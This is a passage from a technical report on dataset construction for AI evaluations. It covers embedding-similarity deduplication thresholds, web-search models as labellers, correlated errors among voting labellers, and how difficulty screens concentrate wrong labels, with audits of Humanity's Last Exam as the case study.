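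Two reviewers labelled 594 of these pairs without seeing the similarity scores, the rules' decisions or each other's labels. They counted a pair as a true match if both items were the same problem, possibly reworded, or if the training item revealed the test question's solution. They did not count problems that shared a template but had different numbers and a different answer. The reviewers agreed on 89% of the pairs, and a third pass settled the rest. Xin divided the pairs into a calibration set of 448, for choosing a threshold, and a held-out set of 146, for checking that threshold on collections and test questions that were not in the calibration set.

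Removing a training item may be correct even if one of its proposed matches is false, because the item may also match another test question. Xin therefore drew a second sample of 80 training items with at least one proposed match, and the reviewers labelled every match for each item. The last column of the table gives the results for this sample. Precision and recall come from the 594 pairs, weighted to represent all the proposed matches.

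| Removal rule | Calibration precision | Calibration recall | Held-out precision | Held-out recall | False removals / items removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 9% | 100% | 7% | 0 / 0 |
| Shared wording | 18% | 26% | 70% | 30% | 1 / 4 |
| Similarity ≥ 0.80 | 5% | 100% | 16% | 99% | 52 / 59 |
| Similarity ≥ 0.85 | 11% | 92% | 28% | 97% | 19 / 25 |
| Similarity ≥ 0.90 | 22% | 67% | 67% | 88% | 3 / 7 |
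| Similarity ≥ 0.95 | 21% | 39% | 82% | 63% | 1 / 5 |
| Similarity ≥ 0.98 | 21% | 32% | 70% | 30% | 1 / 4 |
| With a model's judgement | 95% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 0 / 6 |

At a threshold of 0.80, 52 of the 59 removals were wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.95 increased precision on the held-out pairs from 16% to 82% but cut recall from 99% to 63%. None of the five thresholds reached 90% on both precision and recall.

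Every similarity rule also removes whatever the shared-wording rule removes. At a threshold of 0.98, the embeddings added no further matches among the held-out pairs, so the held-out figures are the same as for the shared-wording rule. The two rules also gave the same counts in the 80-item review, though the embeddings still added a few matches on the calibration pairs. Held-out precision falls when the threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.98, although a stricter threshold would normally raise it, because the correct matches added by the embeddings disappear while the shared-wording rule's mistakes remain.

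Xin's weighted counts let us separate the matches added by embeddings from those found through shared wording. On the held-out pairs, embeddings with a threshold of 0.95 added about 139 correct matches and five wrong ones, a precision of about 97%. On the calibration pairs, the same threshold added about 31 correct matches and 63 wrong ones, a precision of 33%. The embedding model and subject were the same, but the collections and test questions differed. One cause of the gap is the base rate, since about 11% of the proposed held-out matches were real, compared with about 4% of the calibration ones. The embeddings also wrongly accepted a larger share of the false matches in the calibration set.

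Before seeing any labels, Xin decided to choose the lowest threshold with at least 90% precision on the calibration pairs, counting every uncertain pair as wrong. The highest precision at any threshold was 21%. A developer who had looked only at the held-out pairs might reasonably have chosen a threshold of 0.95.

The last rule in the table did far better. It removes exact matches and pairs that a language model judged to be the same problem, or one problem containing the other. For pairs the model has not judged, it requires either very heavy overlap in wording, or a similarity of at least 0.95 and the same final answer. Across all 16 collections, it removed 1,314 items, while the 0.80 threshold removed 16,067. But its calibration precision falls from 95% to 81% if uncertain pairs count as wrong, and 81% also misses the target.

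These results are strong evidence against relying on a low threshold for templated maths problems, but weaker evidence about other material. All the problems were in English, and Xin compared training items with test questions, not test items with one another. The item-level review covered only about five items from each collection, regardless of size, so the 52 false removals out of 59 don't give a rate for all 16,067. The last rule removed only six of the 80 items, and one of those six remained unresolved. The recall figures cover only matches that the original pipeline had proposed, and may be too high if it missed others.

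### What counts as a duplicate

A second measurement makes high similarity look like much better evidence. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of test questions. They define a semantic duplicate as a training item that shares the test item's underlying logic, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other, even if the wording is completely different. In one example, two Python functions flatten a nested list, but one uses a loop and the other calls itself.

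For two programming tests, MBPP and CodeForces, the researchers took the 0.1% of training texts most similar to each question and had a language model judge samples of them. The share of duplicates was near zero at the lowest similarities in this group and 60–85% at similarities above 0.8. In Xin's data, the 0.80 threshold was right for only 5% of calibration pairs and 16% of held-out pairs.

Part of the gap probably arises because the two studies used different material and embedding models. They also defined duplicates differently. Xin counted a problem with changed numbers as a different problem, while Spiesberger and colleagues would probably count many such pairs as duplicates, because the same method solves both. The right definition depends on the purpose. Someone removing repeated facts from a quiz should keep two questions that have different answers. Someone who wants to know how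 many separate skills a maths test covers should be wary of 50 questions from one template, even if their answers all differ.

Similarity also varied among the tests Spiesberger and colleagues examined. For MuSR, a test built on short stories that require reasoning, the highest similarity to any training text was about 0.4, and a manual review found no duplicates. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the search found many exact copies, but most of the other close matches were much easier puzzles of the same type. A threshold of 0.8 would have worked less well for these two tests than for the programming tests.

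Methods that look for shared wording missed nearly all the semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the duplicates they had found against several procedures published by AI developers and against standard alternatives. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the methods together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

### A loose threshold and a second judgement

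In these studies, it works best to use a loose threshold only to propose pairs, and then have a language model or a person decide which are duplicates. Bosse and colleagues' forecasting pipeline worked this way. Reflection did something similar for its programming data, using a model to check whether the solution to a training problem would also solve a test problem with only mechanical changes.

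Having a language model check the matches can greatly change the result. Using embedding similarity alone, Weerawardhena and colleagues estimated that 83% of GSM8K's questions overlapped with Tülu 3, a public training dataset. After the check, the figure was 4.4%. For HumanEval, a programming test, it fell from 100% to 46%. Another training dataset, Open-Platypus, is known to contain problems from a test called MATH, and there the figure fell only from 99.8% to 91%.

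The main drawback of a lower threshold is that the number of pairs to judge grows quickly. Xin's precision figures imply that, at 0.80, a judge would read about six pairs for every true match in the held-out data and about 20 in the calibration data. That is still a tiny fraction of the work of judging every possible pair. The first stage had cut the 3.3 billion possible pairs, from 1.67 million training items and 1,949 test questions, to 21,796. Embedding takes a lot of computing time only for very large collections. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight powerful H100 graphics processors to embed 260 gigabytes of text, but a pool of a few thousand test items is far smaller.

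A model's judgements also contain errors. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to test their judge. It recognised at least 96% of exact or equivalent pairs, but where one task was part of the other, it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 17% of the MBPP pairs. It also accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates. If only one proposed pair in 25 were a true duplicate, more than half of the pairs such a judge accepted could be wrong. The researchers had a stronger model recheck every pair that the first had accepted.

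When reference labels are available, comparing them is an easier check. If two maths problems have different final answers and both labels are correct, they cannot be the same problem. This check doesn't work in the takeover pipeline, which removes duplicates before it has any labels. Even with labels, different yes/no questions would often have the same answer by chance.

A second judgement cannot recover a duplicate that the first stage never proposed, so the loose threshold has to be low enough for the material. A builder can test it by having someone read a random sample of pairs that score just below it. In a small dataset, a person can also read every proposed pair. Xin's two reviewers labelled almost 600 pairs each, which is more than the first stage would propose for many test sets of a few hundred items.

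## Web-search models as labellers

After the takeover pipeline filters its companies and removes near-duplicates, 2,400 remain, none of which has an answer. A web labeller has an easier task than the models the dataset will test because it works after the event. Nobody could know in January 2025 which companies would change hands within the year, but a year later a news article may report the sale. The labeller needs such articles, although the tested models must never have access to them.

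A labeller usually works in a loop. It writes a query, gets a ranked list of pages with a short snippet from each, and opens some of the pages. It then either searches again or returns a label based on what it has read. Some builders run several labellers on each item and combine their labels by vote.

### From query to verdict

A labeller can look up the wrong company with its first query. If a small firm shares its name with a larger one abroad, a search for the name plus "acquired" may return only news of the larger firm's sale, and the labeller then wrongly answers "yes" for the small firm. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction*, faced the same problem when they used search agents to compile politicians' careers. Before each search, they gave the agent details that distinguished the politician from namesakes, such as birth year, nationality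 and known offices. A web address and a registration number would distinguish a company in the same way.

The wording of the query also limits what a labeller can find. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on real business tasks, included a task to write a report on start-ups that had failed while building AI agents. No model mentioned the distressed sale of Robin AI, a prominent case. The models had searched for phrases like "AI agent startups 2025", which mostly returned news of successful funding rounds, and none had searched for failures or bankruptcies. A takeover labeller that searched only for a company's latest news could likewise miss the company's sale.

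A labeller's accuracy also depends on its search tool. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 49% correctly. OpenAI's own search tool raised this to 70%, but Tavily lowered it to 41% and DuckDuckGo to 36%. A builder who changes the search tool should therefore check the labeller's accuracy again, even if the model stays the same.

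Some labellers read too little of what they find. Bosse and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Pro tended to accept Google's snippets at face value, without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. A snippet about one firm's plan to buy another may come from an article about a deal that later collapsed.

A page may also describe a different time from the one the question asks about. One of Bosse and colleagues' questions asked whether the US transport department would list any awards from a road-safety grant on its website between 15 October and 31 December 2025. Gemini 3 Pro saw a "last updated" date within that period on the January 2026 version of the page and used it to settle the question. But that date doesn't show what the department changed. With one prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised that it could not verify the answer, and with another it found archived copies of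 the page from the right weeks.

Pages continue to change after the labeller has read them. Hu and colleagues checked the reference labels in their test, which came from three older benchmarks. Of the errors they found, 76% occurred because the true answer had changed, and another 10% because the cited page no longer supported the answer. The takeover question is safer because it asks about a fixed date, but a company can still rewrite or delete the page that proves the answer.

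Labellers often can't use the best source. Bosse and colleagues found that most current agents struggle to fill in forms, click through to hidden content or extract specific values from long PDFs. For example, the sale of a small private company may appear only in an official register that requires visitors to enter a company number. Agents can usually find the same facts on other pages, but they sometimes misread these secondary sources. A trade magazine may report that a company has "joined forces" with a rival, which could mean a merger or a joint sales campaign.

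Finally, the labeller has to decide which pages to believe. Hu and colleagues gave models fixed sets of documents that always included the correct evidence. GPT-5.4-mini answered 71% of questions correctly when it saw only that evidence, and 65% when the set also contained outdated pages. Accuracy fell to 56% when they added pages that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the whole world. Swapping the dates of correct and misleading documents, without changing their text, lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points, and swapping their web addresses lowered it by 24. A labeller that relies on web addresses might reject a correct report in an obscure local paper because a better-known site has an older version of the story. Some projects, including SimpleQA Verified, reconcile conflicting sources as a separate step.

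### Finding the evidence and using it

When a label is wrong, the labeller may have missed the right page or misused it. Hu and colleagues separated the two by checking whether the search results contained the necessary evidence, then rerunning the model on that evidence alone and again with the other pages added. Among the GPT-5.4 failures they reviewed, 89% involved a mistake made after the search, 28% involved a bad query or a missing page, and some involved both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first two figures were 100% and 23%. In most of the mistakes made after the search, the model could answer correctly from the necessary evidence alone but was misled by the other pages. The samples were small, since GPT-5.4 got only 43 questions wrong in total.

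Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) examined the same division in more detail in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*. They had a small, open nine-billion-parameter model check 293 claims from three fact-checking datasets. The model could label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, or, for one dataset, as having conflicting evidence. To make searching easy, they first gave the model only a small store of passages that human annotators had selected. A single search then found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

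The model still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. For 34 of these, the final verdict was "not enough information", although the annotators had marked the claim as supported or refuted. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of the 34. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model itself gave that verdict. In the other 18, it gave a different verdict, but automatic checks replaced it.

Those checks were meant to stop the system from making claims it could not support. One required a second look at any claim that reported someone's words, which it identified using a list of verbs. It blocked a correct verdict on a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states", because "states" can be a verb. Together, the checks reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65 on the 100 claims taken from real-world fact-checks. A builder who adds safeguards to a labeller should record its verdicts before and after the safeguards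 run.

The researchers then repeated the test with far larger stores, including 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, depending on the dataset. On the 128 Wikipedia claims that had evidence, the model got 101 right both times. The whole loss was on the 65 claims that the annotators had marked as lacking enough information. The model labelled 49 of these correctly with the small stores, many of which held nothing on the subject, but only 14 with all of Wikipedia. With related pages available, it labelled 48 of the 65 "supported" or "refuted".

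Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether some of those verdicts were justified, so the true loss may be smaller. A nine-billion-parameter model is also much weaker than the models builders normally use as labellers, so its error rates are a poor guide to theirs. But the result suggests that giving a labeller the option to answer "undetermined" is not enough, because the labeller may not use it.

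More searching did not help this model much. On 714 further claims, a version that chose its own searches used almost nine model calls per claim and was right 54% of the time, compared with 56% for a single search. Before paying for longer searches, a builder should check, for some labels known to be wrong, whether the labeller had already opened the right page.

### A labelled set of 1,499 questions

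Bosse and colleagues used web labellers for a whole dataset and then measured the errors. Their pipeline generated 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts and kept 1,499, all about events between 15 October and 31 December 2025. It kept a question only if the question got the top rating for both quality and clarity and a model judged that an agent would "very certainly" be able to find the answer. The labellers were therefore probably more accurate on these questions than they would be on questions that had not been screened for easy labelling.

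Labelling took place in mid-January 2026. Three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent, one with a different prompt from the other two, searched for the answer to each question. They disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%, and for these a Claude Opus 4.5 agent acted as tiebreaker. Its answer matched the Gemini majority's 74% of the time. The final labels were 436 "yes", 1,058 "no" and five annulments for questions with no valid answer.

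An expert forecaster hired by the researchers then carefully worked out the answers to 100 randomly chosen questions. This check found four errors: one "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and two questions should have been annulled.

To turn four errors in 100 into an estimate for the whole set, Bosse and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation. They started from a Beta(1,1) distribution, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After a check of n labels finds k errors, the distribution becomes

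Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), with mean (1 + k) / (2 + n).

Here that is Beta(5, 97), which has a mean of 5/102, or 4.9%. The mean is slightly above the raw 4% because the starting distribution is equivalent to adding one wrong label and one right one to the sample. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. For a set of 1,499 questions, the best estimate is about 73 wrong labels, with a plausible range of 24 to 147. This assumes that the expert made no mistakes.

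The labellers annulled too few questions. The expert thought that three of the 100 questions had no valid answer, one because a US government shutdown had halted data collection and two because the named sources did not publish the necessary figures. The labellers annulled only one of these. The same Bayesian calculation puts the share of questions that needed annulling at 3.9%, with a range of 1.1% to 8.4%. Even the bottom of that range would mean about 16 questions in the full set, but the system annulled only five. All five annulments came from Opus, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none.

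Bosse and colleagues attribute this to a bias in Gemini 3 Pro, but their instructions may have contributed. Their published prompt, which they used with slight modifications, requires a yes-or-no answer and allows only "True" or "False" as the resolution. The agent could mention reasons for annulling a question only in a separate field about the weaknesses of its argument.

Other outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions. They accepted 75.2%, dismissed 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or flawed. The rejection rate is about twice the estimated annulment rate of 3.9%, but the two measure slightly different things, because these forecasters judged the questions as written, whereas the expert tried to answer them. The paper compares its 3.9% favourably with the rate of roughly 8% at Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions. But the range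 around the 3.9% includes 8%, so the evidence supports only the claim that the automated questions are about as sound as the human ones.

All five researchers work at FutureSearch, which sells web-research agents, and the labellers ran on the company's own software. FutureSearch has an interest in reporting a low error rate, and one person it had hired checked 100 labels, which leaves the true rate uncertain. Still, an error rate of around 5% is plausible for questions like these, and the paper describes its system's failures in unusual detail.

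### When the search finds nothing

The most instructive of these failures was on a question about whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-linked people or organisations to its sanctions list, under either of two particular orders, before the end of 2025. The Gemini agents found no search results suggesting that it had, and got the answer wrong. A labeller would have had to go through the office's own database to settle the question.

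Finding no report of an event is sometimes good evidence that it did not happen. Bosse and colleagues give the example of the United States attacking Greenland, which would have been widely reported. The same reasoning fails for a technical or bureaucratic event that few journalists would cover, such as the publication of a tender to extend the Blue-Raman cable to East Africa. A labeller can also give up too early. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of web-search agents, found that one open-source system often stopped searching and wrongly concluded that the information could not be found.

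The risk depends on how likely the labeller is to find an event that did happen. Let p be the share of companies that someone really acquired, and d the chance that the labeller finds an acquisition when there was one. If it never invents an acquisition, the share of its "no" labels that are wrong is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose 10% of companies in the pool changed hands. For large firms with heavy news coverage, d might be 95%, and about one "no" in 180 would be wrong. For small private firms, d might be 50%, and about one "no" in 19 would be wrong.

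The labels for the small firms would still be 95% accurate overall, but half of the real takeovers among those firms would be labelled "no". All the errors would be wrong "no" labels, on deals that only a well-informed model would have predicted. A labeller that answered "no" for every company without searching would be 90% accurate. There is a similar risk in Bosse and colleagues' dataset, since about 71% of its labels are "no". Their expert found one wrong "no" and one wrong "yes", too few errors to tell which kind is more common.

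A builder can measure d directly by taking some acquisitions of small firms from an official register and checking how many the labeller finds. The builder can also accept a "no" only when there is a source that would have mentioned the event if it had happened, such as a register entry from January 2026 that still lists the original owners. If the search finds no such source, the label should be "undetermined".

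### Why agreement between labellers can mislead

Suppose three labellers are each wrong on 5% of yes/no items and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two of them are wrong on the same item is

3(0.05)²(0.95) + (0.05)³,

or 0.7%. A majority vote would then remove about six-sevenths of the errors. When all three agreed, they would almost never be wrong.

The table compares this with labellers that share some or all of their errors. Each labeller is wrong on 5% of items in every row. In the middle row, all three make the same mistake on 3% of items, and their other errors are independent.

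| | Majority label is wrong | All three agree | Wrong when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.7% | 86% | 0.01% |
| Same mistake on 3% of items | 3.1% | 94% | 3.2% |
| All errors shared | 5% | 100% | 5% |

As the labellers share more errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct. A unanimous label is about 200 times as likely to be wrong in the middle row as in the top row. A tiebreaker can't correct these errors if the builder uses it only when the labellers disagree.

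Copies of a single model probably share many errors, because they tend to write similar queries, receive the same results and rely on the same sites. In Bosse and colleagues' dataset, the two copies with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while the third, which had a different prompt, disagreed with each of them on about 100. Changing the prompt therefore produced more variety than running the agent again.

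The reported figures suggest that all three copies shared many of their errors. If the copies had erred independently, disagreement on 8.7% of questions would mean that each was wrong about 3% of the time, and a majority vote would be wrong on only about 0.3% of questions. The expert found four errors in 100 questions. The tiebreaker may have caused some of them, but a random 100 questions would include only about nine on which the copies disagreed. Two of the four errors were missed annulments, a mistake that all the Gemini agents tended to make.

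Some disagreement between copies is random. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent their model the same requests twice, with settings meant to make its answers repeatable, its verdict changed on 20 of 293 claims. Voting among copies can remove this kind of variation, but it can't correct an error that every copy makes in reading a page.

Combining different models' answers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta determine the outcomes of 1,189 questions from the betting site Kalshi. The best single model was right on 82.4% of them, a majority vote on 82.9%, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence on 83.4%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right on about 91%. The correlations between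 their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so by the formula for effective votes from the discussion of filters, the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

One likely reason is that all three models read the same evidence. Kota ran a single search for each question and gave every model the same pages, up to ten, so a missing article could mislead all three. Labellers that write their own queries and use different search engines might err more independently, even if they run on the same model. Accuracy fell to 76% when each model could read the others' reasoning and revise its answer, apparently because some models abandoned correct answers after reading confident but wrong ones.

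The weighted vote was 58% accurate on questions about companies, which were among the hardest in this test. There were only 50 of these questions, and an agent that could search repeatedly would probably do better. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone planning to label takeovers with one search per company.

With yes/no labels, two labellers that are both wrong always agree. When a question has more possible answers, labellers can make different mistakes, but they may still make the same one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When all nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Neither study involved web search.

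Dataset builders treat models' majority votes as reference labels. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI agents judge other agents' work. For part of the benchmark, a majority vote of six models, three of them from OpenAI, decided whether each item in a search result was correct.

Agreement is still useful for deciding which labels a person should check. In Kota's test, all three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and 97.9% of those answers were right. On the remaining questions, the weighted vote was right only about 71% of the time. People may also disagree on the hardest questions. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) tested five models with web search on 259 formally disputed outcomes from the betting site Polymarket. The weakest model matched the official decision on 71% of them.

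### What to record with each label

If a dataset stores only "yes" or "no" for each company, an auditor has to repeat the search to check a label. A fuller record lets the auditor see in a minute or two whether the labeller looked up the wrong firm, relied on a snippet or found nothing. The table shows such a record for the small logistics software company from the start of this report, whose sale was announced only in a regional trade paper.

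| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Company | Name, web address and registration number |
| Label | Undetermined |
| Searches | The exact text of all six queries |
| Sources | The address and publication date of each page opened, with a saved copy |
| Time of access | 14 January 2026, 10:32 UTC |
| Deciding quote | None |
| Reason | No report of a sale found; the company register requires a form and remains unchecked |
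| Individual votes | No, no, undetermined |

Several systems store parts of this. Bosse and colleagues told their agents to list every link and record every search verbatim, and warned them that their score would depend partly on how easy their mistakes were to spot. Kota saved the query, the retrieval time, and the title, address, date and main passages of each source. *MExAS* (2026), a benchmark of exhaustive search, had a model review its answer key. For each label, the model had to give a verdict, a short verbatim quote that decided the matter and a one-sentence reason. It could answer "ambiguous" only if the document did not settle the question.

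The quote is especially useful because a simple program can confirm that it appears in the saved page, and a person can then judge whether it supports the label. The saved copy matters because the live page may change. A "no" based on a search that found nothing has no quote, so a builder who requires one will find these labels immediately.

Collecting excerpts can also make the labels more accurate. Zhu and colleagues' agents saved short passages with source links as they searched, and a second model turned these into structured career records. The second model's F1 score was 8.5 percentage points higher with these excerpts than with Wikipedia pages. With the full text of every page the agents had found, roughly ten times as much material, its score was only 3.7 points higher than with Wikipedia pages.

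The complete system, which also gave the second model a written summary of the evidence, cost about $0.15 per politician. About 90% of the facts it recorded were correct, and it found considerably more facts than the Wikipedia pages contained. But the researchers could count only facts that appeared in at least one of the records they compared, so the system's true recall is probably lower than they measured.

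A builder can send the "undetermined" items to a person or drop them. Most will concern obscure companies, so dropping them will shift the dataset towards firms with extensive press coverage. But the builder can count these items and report how they differ from the rest. If the labeller had marked them all "no", nothing in the dataset would distinguish the wrong labels from the right ones.

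## Keeping only the questions that models fail

The takeover pipeline's difficulty screen keeps only the 600 of its 2,340 labelled companies that a few current models get wrong. This leaves room to measure progress. If today's models answer 95% of a benchmark correctly, a much better model can gain only five percentage points, which is hard to tell from luck.

When a model's answer differs from the reference label, either one may be wrong. The screen doesn't distinguish these cases, so it keeps nearly all the items with wrong labels while discarding many of the sound ones.

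### How wrong labels accumulate

Suppose a builder has 2,000 short-answer questions, 100 of which (5%) have wrong labels, and keeps only the questions where a screening model's answer disagrees with the label. The model will rarely make the same mistake as the label, so assume it disagrees with 95 of the 100 wrong labels. If it answers 70% of the 1,900 correctly labelled questions correctly, it fails the other 570. The kept set then has 665 questions, of which 95, or 14%, have wrong labels.

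A better screening model makes this worse. It fails fewer sound questions but still disagrees with the wrong labels.

| Screening model's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Wrong labels kept | Share of kept labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 950 | 95 | 9% |
| 70% | 570 | 95 | 14% |
| 90% | 190 | 95 | 33% |
| 98% | 38 | 95 | 71% |

If e is the share of wrong labels before the screen, a the model's accuracy on sound questions, and d the chance that it disagrees with a wrong label, the share of wrong labels afterwards is

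ed / (ed + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

The screen multiplies the odds that a label is wrong by d / (1 − a), which is about 3 for the 70% model and 9.5 for the 90% model.

Wrong labels also reduce the room for improvement that the screen was meant to create. In the third row, a model that knew every true answer would score only 67%. Developers could spend years trying to close the remaining 33-point gap, which comes from errors in the answer key.

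When a builder screens with several models, the share of wrong labels in the final dataset depends heavily on the rule for combining their results. Suppose three models are each 70% accurate and err independently. If the builder keeps only questions that all three fail, about 51 sound questions and 86 wrong labels remain, so 63% of the labels are wrong. If the builder drops only the questions that all three get right, about 1,248 sound questions and all 100 wrong labels remain, so 7% of the labels are wrong. Real models share errors, so all three fail more of the sound questions and the first rule does less damage than this example suggests.

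The screen removes a wrong label when the screening model makes the same mistake as the labeller. In the takeover dataset, for example, a web labeller may miss an obscure sale and return "no". Without evidence of the sale, the screening model also answers "no", and the screen drops the item as too easy. So the assumption that 95% of wrong labels survive fits random errors in open-ended questions better than systematic errors in yes/no questions.

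With yes/no questions, keeping only those that a model got wrong creates a different problem, because the opposite of that model's answer then matches every label. A builder of a forecasting dataset can avoid this by screening on the forecast and ignoring the outcome. Bosse and colleagues planned a screen of this kind, which would drop questions that a simple forecaster rated nearly certain.

### Humanity's Last Exam

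The best-known benchmark built with a difficulty screen is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, 41% of them in mathematics. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium say in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) that they built it because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, an older test covering many academic subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, attracted by co-authorship and a $500,000 prize pool.

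Contributors had to test each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before submitting it. They also tested text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with a written answer passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

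At this point no reviewer had checked the answers. A contributor with a wrong answer would probably pass the screen at the first attempt, while one with the right answer might have to keep making the question harder. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers and 95% of those passed, they would make up about 3,300 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or a quarter. The true rate is unknown, and some attempts were probably versions of the same question, but the screen could easily have turned a small error rate among contributors into a large one among the questions that passed.

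Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped refine the questions and choose the final set, but the builders did not expect them to verify every solution in full. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, adds that reviewers could skip verifying a solution if it would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for a question that six models had just failed.

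FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them (± 3.7 percentage points). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller set of vetted questions.

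The benchmark's builders responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with the given answer about 18% of the time. Before release, they had also run two audits of 200 questions each, in which students from leading American universities solved the questions in full. They revised the dataset after the first audit and estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five points either way.

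The most thorough check is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Outside experts judged the question, answer and worked solution of each of the 2,500 items. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and internal experts then made the final decision, accepting 668 items unchanged. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for faulty items, and 1,143 repaired items were accepted after a further review. The other 689 items remained undecided.

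One repaired question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share of the draft should be accepted if the same model plays both roles. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics processors introduce small numerical differences. In theory the share is exactly 1, so a model that answered correctly from the algorithm would have been marked wrong.

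### Why the estimates differ

| Check | Questions | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Builders, one dissenter enough | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
| Builders, full review | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree after a fuller review | 18% |
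| Builders, second audit | Sample of the whole set | Auditors disagree after discussion | 15.4% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | The item did not pass unchanged | 73% |

The second and third rows cover the same questions, so seven points of the gap between FutureHouse's estimate and the builders' may be due to the number of reviewers. The builders, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, say that in several cases one reviewer confirmed an answer by finding something that others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. They also argue that some questions draw on contributors' unpublished experiments and some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option. These are reasonable objections to checking answers by literature search. But an answer that nobody else can verify is a weak basis for marking a model wrong, and the builders have an interest in a low estimate.

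The 73% is not an error rate, because Zhai and colleagues accepted an item only if they had positive evidence that it was sound. They left many items undecided because they lacked the expertise or evidence to settle them. Their 1,143 repairs include items where only the worked solution was faulty, a fault that doesn't affect any model's score.

Zhai and colleagues ran models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, which allows a better estimate of how many were faulty. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 percentage points on questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by ten points on the full set. If its accuracy on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that could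 affect scoring. Some of these faults were in the wording or notation, so the share of wrong answers was probably lower, broadly in line with the other estimates.

The paper summarises the overall gains as 7 to 10 points and the gains on faulty questions as 30 to 40. The faulty questions had looked unusually difficult:

| Model | All questions, before | Faulty questions, before | All questions, after | Faulty questions, after |
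|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 19% | 48% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 20% | 47% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 14% | 43% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 8% | 36% | 47% |

Once repaired, they were easier than the repaired set as a whole for all seven models. The gap was 9 to 14 points for five of the models, about three for Claude Opus 4.6 and less than one for Gemini 3 Pro. The derivation predicts this if many of these questions had passed the screen because of their labels rather than their difficulty. However, models proposed some of the repairs and experts saw the models' answers, so the new labels may be biased towards those answers, which would exaggerate the gains.

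The repairs separated two models that had tied but otherwise left the order of the seven models unchanged. They also affected how overconfident the models appeared, because the benchmark had marked some confident, correct answers as wrong. Each answer comes with a confidence figure, and calibration error measures how far these figures are from the model's actual accuracy. On the faulty questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs.

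### Removing the hardest items instead

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed the hardest items, the opposite of a difficulty screen. The benchmark tests models that judge conversations. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same document, one of which contains a deliberate flaw, such as an invented answer. The judge must identify the better conversation and the location and type of the flaw.

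Each item's label comes from the instructions that specified which flaw a model should write and where, not from a person. The label is wrong if the model failed to write that flaw and incomplete if it added a second one. A verifier model screens for these errors but misses some.

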